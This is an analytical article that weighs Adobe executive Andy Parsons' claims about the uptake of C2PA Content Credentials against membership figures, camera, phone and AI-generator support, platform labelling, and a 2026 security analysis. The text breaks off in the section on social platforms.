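# Andy Parsons on the Adoption of Content Credentials, and How Far the Record Bears Him Out

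## What are Content Credentials, and what has Andy Parsons said about their uptake?

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and editing history, attached to images, video and audio. A record can include the camera or program that made the file, the date, later edits and any use of generative AI. Promoters often compare them to the nutrition labels on food. The standard behind them is open, so any company can build them into a camera, an image generator or a website without asking permission.

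Andy Parsons of Adobe has reported since 2020 on how many companies have adopted Content Credentials. He joined early that year as Head of Engineering for the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), as he announced in *Welcome Andy Parsons*. *Andy Parsons (Adobe/C2PA)*, from the picture-industry association CEPIC, now lists him as Adobe's Global Head of Content Authenticity and a member of the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the standard. Few people can be better placed to know what has shipped and what has stalled. But he also has an interest in the credentials' success, because Adobe sells products that use them and his team exists to spread them.

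### The CAI and C2PA

Adobe announced the CAI at its MAX conference in November 2019, with Twitter and The New York Times as founding partners. The CAI was originally meant to write the standard itself. Parsons (2020), in *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative*, wrote that its mission was to "develop the industry standard for verifiable content attribution". In February 2021, Adobe, Microsoft, Truepic, Arm, Intel and the BBC founded C2PA as a separate organisation for that work, and a draft specification followed in September. Both dates come from Adobe's list of Parsons' posts, *Andy Parsons*.

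C2PA now publishes the specification, while the CAI is a community of several thousand members that campaigns for it and gives away software for it. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, notes that people often use "C2PA", "CAI" and "Content Credentials" interchangeably, though the last is strictly the technology's brand name. Parsons uses "we" for Adobe, the CAI and C2PA, sometimes switching within a paragraph, so readers have to check which of them did what he describes.

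### How a credential works

When a camera that supports Content Credentials saves a news photograph, its software writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds and makes two compulsory. One records an action, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, ties the record to that picture with a hash, a short string of characters that the software computes from the file's bytes. If anyone changes those bytes, the same computation gives a different string.

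The software then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate from an outside authority links the key to its holder, much as a certificate lets a web browser confirm it has reached a bank's real site. The camera can also fetch a timestamp from a trusted service, so the credential can still be checked after the certificate expires.

A program called a validator checks the credential. It recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one, tests the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list that C2PA maintains. If someone crops the picture using software that supports the standard, the software writes a new credential that lists the original as an "ingredient", so the history builds up. The text prompt for an AI image can also be an ingredient.

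The tool signs Content Credentials. A newspaper that wants its own name on the record has to add a second signed statement, with a second certificate, under an extension of the standard, as IPTC explains.

A valid result is supposed to mean that nobody has altered the record since signing, that the record belongs to this file, and that the signer's certificate comes from an approved source. It does not show whether the picture is misleading. A photograph of a staged scene passes every check, and so does a false caption if the publisher signs it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise write in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A validator reads what the signer recorded and does not examine the picture for traces of AI.

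A missing credential shows nothing about whether a picture is authentic. The camera may be too old to sign, or the AI generator may not support the standard. A website may have dropped the record on upload, or someone may have deliberately removed it, which is easy because the designers made it removable. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be a warning sign. That could only work once nearly every legitimate tool signs and nearly every website keeps the record. Anyone who applied the rule today would doubt many genuine photographs. Young and colleagues recognize this danger and ask the industry to work on credential display and media literacy so that people keep trusting authentic pictures that lack credentials.

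### Have the advocates overstated it?

The sharpest criticism comes from Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis published in April by a team from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They argue that promotional materials and C2PA's advocates "have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers". People hear "authentic" when the credential offers only provenance, the history of a file. They cite a three-minute Adobe promotional video from 2025 as an example, but name no individual.

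Parsons has a fair answer to this part of the charge. In his first post, he wrote that attribution was "not the entirety of a solution" and listed it alongside education and detecting fakes. In October 2024, he wrote in Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* that credentials "are not a silver bullet". He used the phrase again in early 2026, in an interview with The Verge that Digitpatrox reposted as *If Big Tech cared about fighting AI slop, we wouldn't be drowning in it*: "This is not a silver bullet. It does solve a whole class of problems." C2PA also writes in its explainer that the technology is not a cure-all for misinformation.

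The looser language appears alongside the caveats. The same anniversary post describes authentic content as "verifiably recording real-world events", which is more than a signature can establish. The CAI's yearly review, *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, looks forward to a future "where truth is defended not by claims, but by verifiable context". A reader who took either line literally would make the mistake that Golaszewski and colleagues describe.

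Golaszewski and colleagues also argue that credentials fail within their intended scope. They examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and found that it does not deliver even the two security properties it promises, which are that validators will detect tampering with the credential and with the protected parts of the file. Parsons' caveat that credentials are "not a silver bullet" doesn't address this argument, because it covers only problems outside that scope.

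In one of their cases, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. In a second case, the researchers changed the GPS location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The standard lets a tool exclude some bytes from the hash for privacy, and the phone stores its location data there, so the validator did not detect the change and displayed the false location. A third picture, from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State, passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

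These demonstrations don't show how often anyone exploits such gaps in practice. On revocation, however, C2PA's own explainer supports the critics, since it only recommends that tools include information on whether a certificate is still good. Timestamps are disputed, as IPTC wrote in July 2026 that recent versions had dealt with the early security problems, partly by requiring secure timestamps, but Golaszewski and colleagues had reported in April that an attacker could still replace a timestamp undetected. They do credit version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but they advise keeping credentials out of high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosure and legal evidence for now. This is a serious objection because Adobe and its partners built credentials partly for journalism.

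### From the file to the viewer

Even a flawless credential helps a viewer only if it is attached, preserved and displayed. A tool must attach it when someone captures, generates or edits the file. The credential must then survive uploading, compression and copying, or at least remain recoverable. Finally, a website or app must show the viewer the credential or a label based on it.

Content Credentials are hard to preserve because social media sites routinely resize and recompress uploads. The picture looks the same afterwards, but its bytes differ, so it no longer matches the old hash. Many sites also discard the attached record. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the credential online and find it again through an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from the picture's content. The CAI calls the combination Durable Content Credentials.

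Watermarking and fingerprinting help, but IPTC warns that all current methods produce both misses and false matches. Because fingerprints match near-duplicates as well as exact copies, C2PA recommends that a person review the matches. Adobe has published its watermark, TrustMark, as an open specification, so anyone can work out how to undo it. IPTC therefore regards it as protection only against accidental loss.

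The companies that run websites choose whether to display Content Credentials. In July 2026 IPTC wrote that viewers see credentials only if they have a browser extension or the site shows them. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials but strips the credentials from the copy it serves, so readers can't check that copy with an independent validator.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI companies sign 60% of all AI images, that half of the signed images still have a usable credential when a platform reads them, and that platforms label half of those. Viewers then see a label on 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15% of AI images. If AI companies signed every image, the figure would rise only to 25%, because the other two steps would still lose three images in four. If signing stayed at 60% and platforms labelled every image with a usable credential, it would rise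 to 30%. A report of 60% uptake and a complaint that labels are rare can therefore both be true. Measured rates differ by platform. When the news outlet Indicator posted AI content to several of them, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of it, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

A company can use the standard without joining the CAI or C2PA. IPTC notes that many organisations are working on support but have yet to launch it.

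### What Parsons has said about the pace

Parsons's most confident general statement is the anniversary post, which Adobe lists under his name and dates 14 October 2024. He headed his account of the year "mainstream momentum", reported new adoption "almost weekly", and wrote that the standard had been devised, published, adopted internationally and broadly implemented at "historically unprecedented speed".

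Some parts of the claim hold up better than others. C2PA did write the standard quickly, with a public draft about seven months after its founding. "Historically unprecedented" is impossible to assess as it stands, because Parsons names no other standard for comparison. His claim of broad implementation fits badly with an earlier passage in the same post, where he praises social platforms, AI companies and camera makers for "beginning to implement" the technology. He also called the standard "on track" for adoption by ISO, the international standards organisation, but gave no date. Eighteen months later, Golaszewski and colleagues wrote that C2PA was not an international standard.

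Parsons also wrote in the post that for the solution to work, "we need consistent and effective implementation", and that getting products from different companies to work together "remains an intense and complex task". He described the journey ahead as long.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's review at the start of 2026 describes "the beginning of a shift from 'supported' to truly 'relied upon'". It bases this on the specification itself, an extension that covers creators' identity, and C2PA's Conformance Program, which checks that products implement the standard properly.

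The review offers little support for the second half of the phrase, about reliance. Its examples are a Google phone for consumers and a Sony video camera for professionals, both of which attach credentials. Relying on credentials would mean opening them and acting on what they show, and on this the review says only that end users are coming to understand them "little by little".

C2PA's Conformance Program requires applicants to sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that their products comply. Golaszewski and colleagues object that this is largely self-reporting, since nobody inspects the source code or tests how the product behaves. If both descriptions are accurate, as they may well be, a place on the approved list provides some assurance, but much less than an independent audit would.

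The review is more sober about the pace of adoption than the anniversary post. It calls the open-standards route "slow, frustrating and rewarding in turns", and concedes that "user experiences must continue to improve" and that education has to grow along with adoption. Parsons was blunter a few weeks later, telling The Verge that he understood "potential frustration that there could be more and faster", and that visible evidence of C2PA across online platforms was coming "more slowly than any of us would like". These remarks don't quite take back the 2024 boast, which was about a standard and the companies taking it up, because in 2026 he was answering a question about what people can see on their screens.

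## What do the membership numbers and committee seats show?

The CAI had over 750 members in 2022, according to *Content Authenticity Initiative*, a page for that year's Online News Association conference (ONA22). It passed 1,000 in spring 2023, as it announced in *Reaching Major Milestones with 1,000-Members, Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly*. Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* (2024) gave a count of over 3,300 on 18 September 2024, and less than four weeks later Parsons gave more than 3,700 in his anniversary post for Adobe. The CAI published *4,000 members* in late 2024 and *5,000 members* (2025) eight months later. Its yearly review reported more than 6,000 at the start of 2026.

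| CAI members | Reached | Time per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Spring 2023 | About 41 months from launch |
| 4,000 | Late 2024 | Six to seven months on average |
| 5,000 | Mid-2025 | Eight months |
| 6,000 | By the start of 2026 | About six months at most |

Growth was much faster after the first thousand members, but the pace has hardly changed since spring 2023. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) gained about 3,000 members in the roughly 20 months to late 2024 and about 2,000 in the next 13 or 14 months, or roughly 150 a month in both periods. In its 5,000-member post, the CAI took the total as a sign of how rapidly the movement "is accelerating", but the fifth thousand took longer to reach than the previous three had on average. These calculations are rough because every count is a round minimum. The apparent jump of 400 between September and October 2024 may only mean that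 Adobe's September figure was out of date.

### Who counts as a member

Membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is "free and open to all", according to its sign-up page, *Build a more trustworthy web*. Its 4,000-member post describes the members as "individuals and organizations", so a freelance photographer counts as much towards the total as Microsoft. Members get news, events and private working sessions, and the CAI's *Our members* page adds help with prototypes. Neither the sign-up page nor *Our members* lists any duty to attach, preserve or display credentials.

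Parsons didn't make this clear in the anniversary post. He described the 3,700 as "consisting of major industry players" and then named types of organisation, from camera makers to non-profits. A reader could easily conclude that 3,700 organisations had signed up.

A month earlier, after Fujifilm joined Sony, Canon, Nikon and Leica as a member of the CAI, C2PA or both, Adobe had gone further, concluding that over 90% of digital camera makers "have committed to providing transparency at the point of capture". Fujifilm had announced such a commitment for two of its camera series, but membership alone does not require one. Adobe's post named only two cameras with built-in credentials, both Leicas.

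The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) has been more careful at other times. In mid-2025 it wrote that growth meant "so much more than amassing the next 1,000" members, and it put real-world adoption first among its goals. Most of the highlights in that post were products. One came from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the web and had begun to let website owners preserve credentials. Cloudflare is not on C2PA's membership list, so the standards body's count can leave out even a large implementer.

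### Did 6,000 organisations have live applications?

C2PA made a much bigger claim in February 2026, in a notice marking its fifth anniversary. In the version dated 13 February, C2PA (2026) wrote that "thousands of companies and organizations implement and contribute to" the development of Content Credentials. In the version dated 23 February, C2PA (2026) replaced this with "More than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials". The second wording is more specific, because the first could include organisations that help to write the standard without using it.

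C2PA has far fewer than 6,000 members. On 25 November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* page listed 11 steering members, 37 general members and about 450 contributors, or roughly 500 in all.

Affiliates could in principle make up the difference. C2PA took its membership agreement from the Joint Development Foundation, the non-profit that provides its legal structure. The agreement defines an affiliate as a parent, subsidiary or sister company under majority control. Five hundred members would need about 11 affiliates each to reach 6,000, and each affiliate would need its own live application. Sony might manage that, but many of the contributors look like very small firms that could not.

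The number more likely came from the Content Authenticity Initiative, whose review had given the size of its community as "more than 6,000 members" only weeks earlier. This is an inference, because C2PA does not explain the figure. If it is right, C2PA presented sign-ups to a free community as organisations with working products. Nothing connects Parsons with the wording, although he sits on C2PA's steering committee.

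The Next Web then repeated the figure in *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (May 2026), attributing "more than 6,000 members and affiliates" to C2PA itself. That is about twelve times the number on C2PA's list six months later.

A count of approved products would be a better test. C2PA quietly opened its Conformance Program at a conference in New York in June 2025 and was taking applications in earnest by that autumn, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The program covers software and devices that create credentials, validators that check them, and the authorities that issue certificates. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that makers of credential-creating products must describe, among other things, how the product generates and stores its keys. C2PA then assigns the product one of two assurance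 levels. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level.

C2PA publishes the approved products in a searchable online list, the Conformance Explorer. The CAI's review mentions only a "growing cohort" of them, and the February notice gives no total either. C2PA announced 6,000 live applications but not the number of approved products, the one figure readers could have checked against the list.

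Even a count of conforming products would have been a minimum, since a company can use the standard without going through the conformance program. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Marketplace* puts a tick beside conforming products to distinguish them from other implementations. Older products could also rely on an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026 while letting existing certificates run until they expire. OpenAI began attaching credentials in 2024 but announced its conformance only in 2026, in *Advancing content provenance*. For those two years, a count of conforming products would have left OpenAI out even though it was using the standard.

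IPTC instead looks for credentials in images already online. For 1 July 2026, its *C2PA content credentials* reports 15 images with a credential out of 6,845 fetched by IPTC's crawler, or 0.22%. The share was 0.09% on 19 May. Fifteen images are too few to establish a trend, and because websites often strip credentials, the result doesn't measure how many companies attach them. But it suggests that someone browsing the web would rarely come across the output of those 6,000 live applications.

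### What a steering seat gives and what it requires

C2PA charges for the membership levels that carry more influence. Its introduction for prospective members describes three levels (C2PA, 2025). Anyone can become a contributor for free. General members apply and pay $5,000 a year, while steering members are invited and pay $27,000. Both paid levels also require a separate Linux Foundation membership. These sums are trivial for a company like Google, so paying them is little evidence of how serious it is about Content Credentials.

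Each steering member names one participant to the committee that governs C2PA. The committee approves new versions of the specification, sets up working groups and decides whether to submit the standard to a body such as ISO. It aims for consensus, but if it can't reach one, a decision needs the votes of three-quarters of the steering members who have been attending, with one vote per company. When a working group can't reach consensus, general members can vote but contributors can't.

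The main thing a company gives up is patent income. The Joint Development Foundation's agreement requires members who join the technical working group to license any patents essential to the standard free of charge, unless they give notice in time to exclude them. This concession matters because it lets a small camera maker or news site adopt the standard with less fear that one of the companies that wrote it will charge patent fees.

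The agreement requires nothing comparable on products. No member at any level "is obligated to announce or market any products" based on C2PA's work, so a platform could hold a seat without showing its users any credentials. Under C2PA's charter, the committee is responsible for drawing up guidelines on adoption by social media and messaging platforms, but that responsibility belongs to the committee as a whole.

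The committee seats that Parsons and Adobe have emphasized most were all filled in 2024. According to C2PA's *News*, Google joined the committee on 8 February, OpenAI on 7 May, Meta on 5 September and Amazon a week after Meta. The page lists no further arrivals until 27 July 2026, when C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had moved up from general member. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok had already made its own announcement on 10 July.

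C2PA has announced fourteen steering members since 2021, including its six founders, and eleven remain. Twitter has left. Arm and Intel, both founders, have moved to lower membership levels, Arm to general member and Intel to contributor, which is free. C2PA announced the arrivals, but its news page has no announcements of these three changes.

A committee seat is a poor guide to what a company does with credentials. In September 2024 Adobe listed the new seats as "significant" milestones, alongside product plans. Its entry for OpenAI mentioned only the seat, although it was surely more useful to know that OpenAI started attaching credentials to its images that year. Amazon announced its seat at the same time as its plan to attach credentials. Pinterest is not on C2PA's list, yet it did far better in Indicator's labelling test than Instagram, whose owner Meta has a seat.

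### The case for counting members anyway

There is still a good argument for caring about membership. A camera maker gains little from signing photographs if no website reads the signatures, and a website gains little from reading them if hardly any files are signed. The first companies to adopt the system therefore spend money before they see much benefit. A long list of other members makes that spending easier to justify to a board or finance department, even if none of those members has promised anything.

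Santiago Lyon, a former director of photography at the Associated Press, made a version of this argument in the Content Authenticity Initiative's post about reaching 4,000 members, writing that the new total brought the community "closer to critical mass". The initiative called broad collaboration "the most important ingredient to achieving adoption" in its 2026 review.

The argument is much stronger for the committee than for the CAI's 6,000 members. Membership of C2PA extends to a company's affiliates, so the eleven seats cover YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn as well as several of the most widely used AI image generators. If those companies alone attached, preserved and displayed credentials consistently, they would cover a large share of what people see online. A thousand more individual CAI members would make very little difference to that share. But neither Apple nor the image generator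 Midjourney appears on C2PA's list.

Some backers have gone on to release products. Google took its seat in February 2024 and the following year released a phone that signs its photographs. But any one company's decision achieves less as the number of tools grows. When OpenAI joined, *Inside OpenAI's new plan for fighting deepfakes*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, described the move as an endorsement of the metadata approach, but noted that most media uploaded to social platforms probably came from tools that add no credentials.

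### How Twitter left

Twitter is the clearest example of a backer that dropped out. It was a founding partner of the CAI in 2019 and joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2021. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and later renamed it X. techyes' *X is working on 'Made with AI' labels* (2026), a repost of a short item from The Verge, describes C2PA as "a standard that X abandoned after Elon Musk stepped in".

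A member can leave C2PA just by notifying its chair in writing, and the withdrawal takes effect when the notice arrives. The member remains bound by its existing patent commitments but takes on no new ones. The CAI doesn't mention departures in its milestone posts, so the 6,000 may include members who lost interest years ago.

By November 2026 Twitter's name was no longer on C2PA's list. The contributors include an entry for "X", with nothing to identify the company. If it is the social network, it has rejoined at the free level, without the vote it had in 2021.

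X has meanwhile been working on its own labels. In February 2026, The Verge described a switch that would let users declare AI content themselves, possibly in response to an order from India that platforms adopt provenance systems such as C2PA. In November, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was testing labels based on automated detection. The labels would show users why the system had flagged a post, and creators could dispute the result.

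## Do AI image generators and cameras attach credentials?

Adobe, OpenAI and Google now attach signed credentials to the images their AI tools make. Camera makers have been much slower. Of the five that Adobe counted as "committed" in 2024, two did not offer credentials at the start of December 2026.

### Image generators

In spring 2023, when Adobe's image generator Firefly was still in beta, the Content Authenticity Initiative wrote that every asset made with it had a credential naming the model and its version. According to Adobe's *Content Credentials overview*, last updated in April 2026, the company still automatically applies credentials to content generated in Firefly or through its API, which lets other companies build Firefly into their own software. The overview lists no exceptions. Every image generated in Adobe's marketing software also gets a new credential, according to Adobe's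 *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant*.

These are Adobe's descriptions of its own products, and Indicator's audit did not include Firefly. But there is little reason to doubt them, since anyone can check a Firefly image with a free tool. By contrast, users choose whether to add credentials to work they make by hand in Photoshop, and Creative Boom's *Why I think Adobe's approach to AI is worth supporting* urged subscribers in 2025 to tick the box for every new piece.

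OpenAI began attaching credentials to images from its generator DALL·E 3 in 2024. It later added them to the output of its newer image generator, ImageGen, and its video generator, Sora, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). By November 2026, images from ChatGPT or OpenAI's API had both a credential and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI says on its help page that it uses both because a screenshot or file conversion can remove the credential, while the watermark may survive.

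OpenAI exempts API models it is about to retire, including gpt-image-1, gpt-image-1.5 and sora-2, which matters while other companies' apps still run on them. Coverage also varies for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Audio gets the watermark but no credential. OpenAI has discontinued Sora, so there is no current video practice to check.

Google was slower to attach credentials. It joined C2PA's steering committee in February 2024, but two years later Google Cloud listed only one model whose output it signed automatically, Gemini 3 Pro Image. Google had introduced credentials for that model, better known as Nano Banana Pro, in its Gemini app, its cloud service and Google Ads, according to its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. By July 2026, the list had grown to 21 model names, including preview versions, covering models that make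 images, video and music. Indicator had also found in March that Google was applying credentials more consistently than in Indicator's first audit the previous October.

In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from images, videos and songs made with Gemini. The credential and SynthID stay in the file, Digital Pakistan reports. Without the visible watermark, a viewer needs software that reads these hidden signals to identify a picture as made with Gemini.

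Amazon's promise was narrower. In September 2024, Adobe reported that Amazon would attach credentials to images from versions 1 and 2 of its Titan Image Generator, which it offers to businesses. Because this was a plan and covered only two models, it is weak evidence about what Amazon's customers get today.

Indicator generated images and videos with meta.ai for its March 2026 audit and found that Meta did not seem to be adding credentials to them, even though Meta had by then held a committee seat for eighteen months. When someone posts a meta.ai picture on another company's platform, that platform has no credential to read.

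It is less clear whether other generators attach credentials. The Next Web wrote in May 2026 that the makers of many AI tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards, but it named none. Midjourney is absent from C2PA's membership list, which at most suggests that its images lack credentials. Anyone who runs an openly released model on their own computer can leave out signing. People who want to deceive have an obvious reason to pick such a model, so the most harmful AI images are probably among the least likely to have credentials.

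### The "Do Not Train" forecast

In the same 2023 post, the Content Authenticity Initiative promoted a "Do Not Train" credential, which would let creators tell AI developers not to train on their work. Version 1.3 of C2PA's specification had just added it to the standard. The initiative believed the credential would be "adopted quickly across industry" and wrote that, once adopted, it would prevent AI developers from training on marked work.

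The credential was a signed statement inside the file, with separate labels for data mining, AI training, generative AI training and inference (feeding the work to a finished model). It only worked if a company gathering training images looked for it and chose to obey it. Many of the copies the company gathered would have lost the statement.

Parsons demonstrated the feature at an Adobe conference in London in spring 2025, two years after the forecast. When Creative Boom's reporter asked whether any AI company apart from Adobe had agreed to respect it, Parsons' answer was "a simple, and pointed, no".

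The two supporters Adobe listed in April 2026 were its own Firefly and Spawning, a start-up that makes opt-out tools for artists. Firefly's support requires very little of Adobe. The company says it trains Firefly only on Adobe Stock, its own picture library, so it would have no reason to collect other people's marked work from the web.

C2PA had meanwhile dropped the statement from its specification. In March 2024, Laurent Le Meur noted on a mailing list of W3C, the web standards body, that version 2.0 no longer supported the statement, and asked where it had gone. Rosenthol (2024), who works for Adobe and was C2PA's technical chair, replied that "we have moved" it to a new group concerned with identity, authorship and ownership, and that it was technically unchanged. That group was the Creator Assertions Working Group, led by Eric Scouten, also of Adobe. The labels had to change from "c2pa"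 to "cawg" because the statement was no longer a C2PA product.

The training and data mining statement still exists. The Creator Assertions Working Group published its own version, then a revised draft in July 2024, *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024). The group now belongs to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, whose *Creator Assertions* lists the statement among its active work. The Content Authenticity Initiative says developers who use its free tools should use the new labels (*Writing assertions and actions*).

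In January 2026, C2PA (2026) published a correction after an EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions" (TDM means text and data mining). C2PA wrote that its specification contains no standard TDM assertion and that such technologies are "not in scope", though others can build extensions. This is accurate for the current specification, but C2PA did not mention that version 1.3 had included one.

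The forecast was wrong. AI companies did not adopt the credential quickly, and within a year C2PA removed from its specification what the Content Authenticity Initiative had called a "universal standard". Le Meur had warned that removing it could suggest "C2PA is not interested in opt-out after all", and the 2026 notice gives much the same impression, though handing the work to a specialist group may have been sensible.

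### Cameras

Adobe's 90% figure from September 2024 doesn't match a count of makers. It was based on the memberships of five companies. The Content Authenticity Initiative later announced that Panasonic, the sixth maker, had joined only in April 2025, and five out of six is 83%. Adobe may have meant the five companies' share of camera sales, but it gave no source.

The table shows what the five had released by 2 December 2026.

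| Maker | Models | Who can use it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P, M11-D, SL3-S | Any buyer | Built into the camera |
| Sony | Ten Alpha and FX models | News organisations; individuals since 2 December 2026 | Paid yearly licence for individuals |
| Canon | EOS R1, EOS R5 Mark II | News organisations | Paid activation |
| Nikon | Z6 III | Nobody at present | Service suspended since September 2025 |
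| Fujifilm | None | Nobody | Nothing released |

Leica was the first camera maker to build in credentials, with the M11-P in 2023, followed by the M11-D in September 2024 and the SL3-S in January 2025. It puts a dedicated chip in the camera, so, as The Phoblographer points out, anyone who buys one can use credentials. But Leica is a small luxury maker, and its cameras account for very few of the world's photographs.

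Sony matters more. It has been on C2PA's steering committee since March 2022 and is now co-chair, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. From 2023 it offered signing only to news organisations, at first in field trials. Individual photographers couldn't get it until 2 December 2026, Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. They need a compatible camera and a licence costing $24.99 a year, and the camera then signs still photographs automatically. Several of the ten compatible models are years old, so many owners won't have to buy a new camera.

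Sony charges separately for web reports that photographers can share to show how a picture was made. Up to 30 reports a month cost another $7.99 a month, which brings the yearly total to about $121 before tax. The reports can use depth information to show that the camera photographed a real, three-dimensional subject rather than a picture on a screen, although Stout notes that the check is sometimes inconclusive. In July 2025, Sony also announced the PXW-Z300, a camcorder that signs video, but Sony's video verification service is still only for news organisations.

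Canon joined the CAI and C2PA in 2023. Canon (2026) announced the launch of its Content Credentials system in May for news organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Reuters tested the two supported cameras beforehand and found that they produced provenance data reliably. However, the recorded time of capture comes from the camera's clock, and Canon doesn't guarantee that it is right.

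Nikon took the longest of the camera makers to release credentials and offered them for the shortest time. Nikon says that in 2021 it became the first camera maker to join both the CAI and C2PA. It demonstrated credentials on its flagship Z9 at an event in December 2023 (Content Authenticity Initiative, *CAI Symposium 2023*, 2023). In October 2024, a month after Adobe's 90% claim, it was still developing the software for a cheaper model, the Z6 III (Nikon, 2024). It released that software on 27 August 2025 and described the Z6 III as its first product to support its credentials service.

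Photographers had to register, request a certificate, import it and then switch the feature on in the Nikon camera's menu. Nikon confirmed a technical problem on 4 September, eight days after the release, and then suspended the service, according to an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It also told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as reported in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. That was the responsible choice, but the service had still not returned by December 2026. In April 2026, Adobe's overview nevertheless named the Z9 as a camera that can use Content Credentials.

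Fujifilm has been even slower. It promised credentials for its GFX and X series in May 2024, but two and a half years later Stout reports that neither Fujifilm nor Panasonic has released anything.

An ordinary buyer could get a signing camera from one of Adobe's five makers in September 2024, and from two in December 2026. Adobe's claim was not plainly false, because "committed" is a weak word. But Adobe also wrote that these commitments meant "we should see more use of Content Credentials soon", and more than two years later that has not happened for most photographers.

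### Phones

People take most of their pictures with phones, so a single popular phone could matter more than all the cameras in the table. Samsung's Galaxy S25 series, released in February 2025, was the first phone range with built-in support, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative. The phones attach credentials to content created or edited with generative AI, such as a picture with an AI-made background, but not to ordinary snapshots.

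Google went further with the Pixel 10, whose camera app signs photographs as people take them. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google announced that Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones would soon sign video as well (TechSpot, *Google is making AI images easier to create*, 2026). Including older phones is important because most people keep a phone for several years.

Apple built its own system, Reference Image, which it announced on 9 September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). When the photographer selects a special camera mode, the sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's software can alter it. A secure chip signs other details, such as the zoom. If the photographer later chooses to "develop" the picture, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the data into a viewable image and sign the result. The photographer can still edit the normal photo, and a viewer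 can compare it with the reference image.

Six days later, Apple (2026) published a technical account criticising C2PA-based systems. Apple argued that these systems attach their record after capture, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can corrupt it without the viewer knowing. It also warned that such systems can link a picture to a device or a person, which may endanger photographers in hostile places. Apple's own reference images all have the same Apple signature, and an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) described the design as moving trust away from C2PA.

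Golaszewski and colleagues had also found ways to alter pictures without failing validation, so Apple's criticism isn't only marketing, even though it has a product to sell. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls Apple's method the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. Gregory worked on C2PA's guiding principles, which makes the praise notable, though Apple had briefed Gregory before the launch. Gregory also notes that Apple doesn't say whether its fraud checks can catch someone photographing a screen, a common way to fool such systems.

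A Content Credential can list the edits and the programs that made them, whereas Apple's system leaves the viewer to compare two pictures and spot the changes. A newspaper might reasonably want both. Apple's choice is still a setback for the campaign that Parsons leads, because Apple has accepted the case for provenance without adopting Content Credentials for what it calls "the world's most popular camera."

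Reference Image won't be common for some time. It works only on the two most expensive models in the new range, and only when the photographer turns it on. At launch, Apple did not offer it in China, and iPhone owners in the EU could view reference images but not capture them. Apple also plans to add Google's SynthID watermark to most edited images in a later update.

### The share of images with credentials

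IPTC's crawl of the web in July 2026 found credentials on 0.22% of images. This is one measurement of how many pictures in circulation have them, which lists of products don't show. If the crawler's images were a random sample, chance alone would allow a true share between about 0.12% and 0.36%. The share that had a credential when they were made must be higher, but the crawl can't show by how much. The crawl also includes pictures made before any tool could sign them, so a crawl of this kind would show a low figure for years even if every camera and AI generator began signing tomorrow.

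## Do social platforms show credentials to their users?

Most people will only learn about a picture's credential from the platform where they see it. Platforms label some AI content, but independent tests have found that they miss much of it.

Adobe's September 2024 post gave a more hopeful picture, though most of what it described was still to come. Adobe called TikTok "the first social media platform to support Content Credentials" and wrote that the platform would label AI content uploaded with a credential. LinkedIn had announced that it would display credentials "prominently", and Meta was supporting them as part of its approach to labelling AI content. Google planned to tell Search users whether an image with C2PA metadata came from AI tools. It was also building credentials into its ad systems and "exploring" ways to show YouTube viewers that a camera had captured a video.

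### What users see now

LinkedIn has come closest to showing the credential itself, though its small "cr" pin in the corner of a picture is not very prominent. In April 2025 it planned to let people hover over the pin to see the verified name of a creator who had signed the picture with Adobe's free app, according to PetaPixel's *Why Photographers Should Care About the New Content Authenticity App*.

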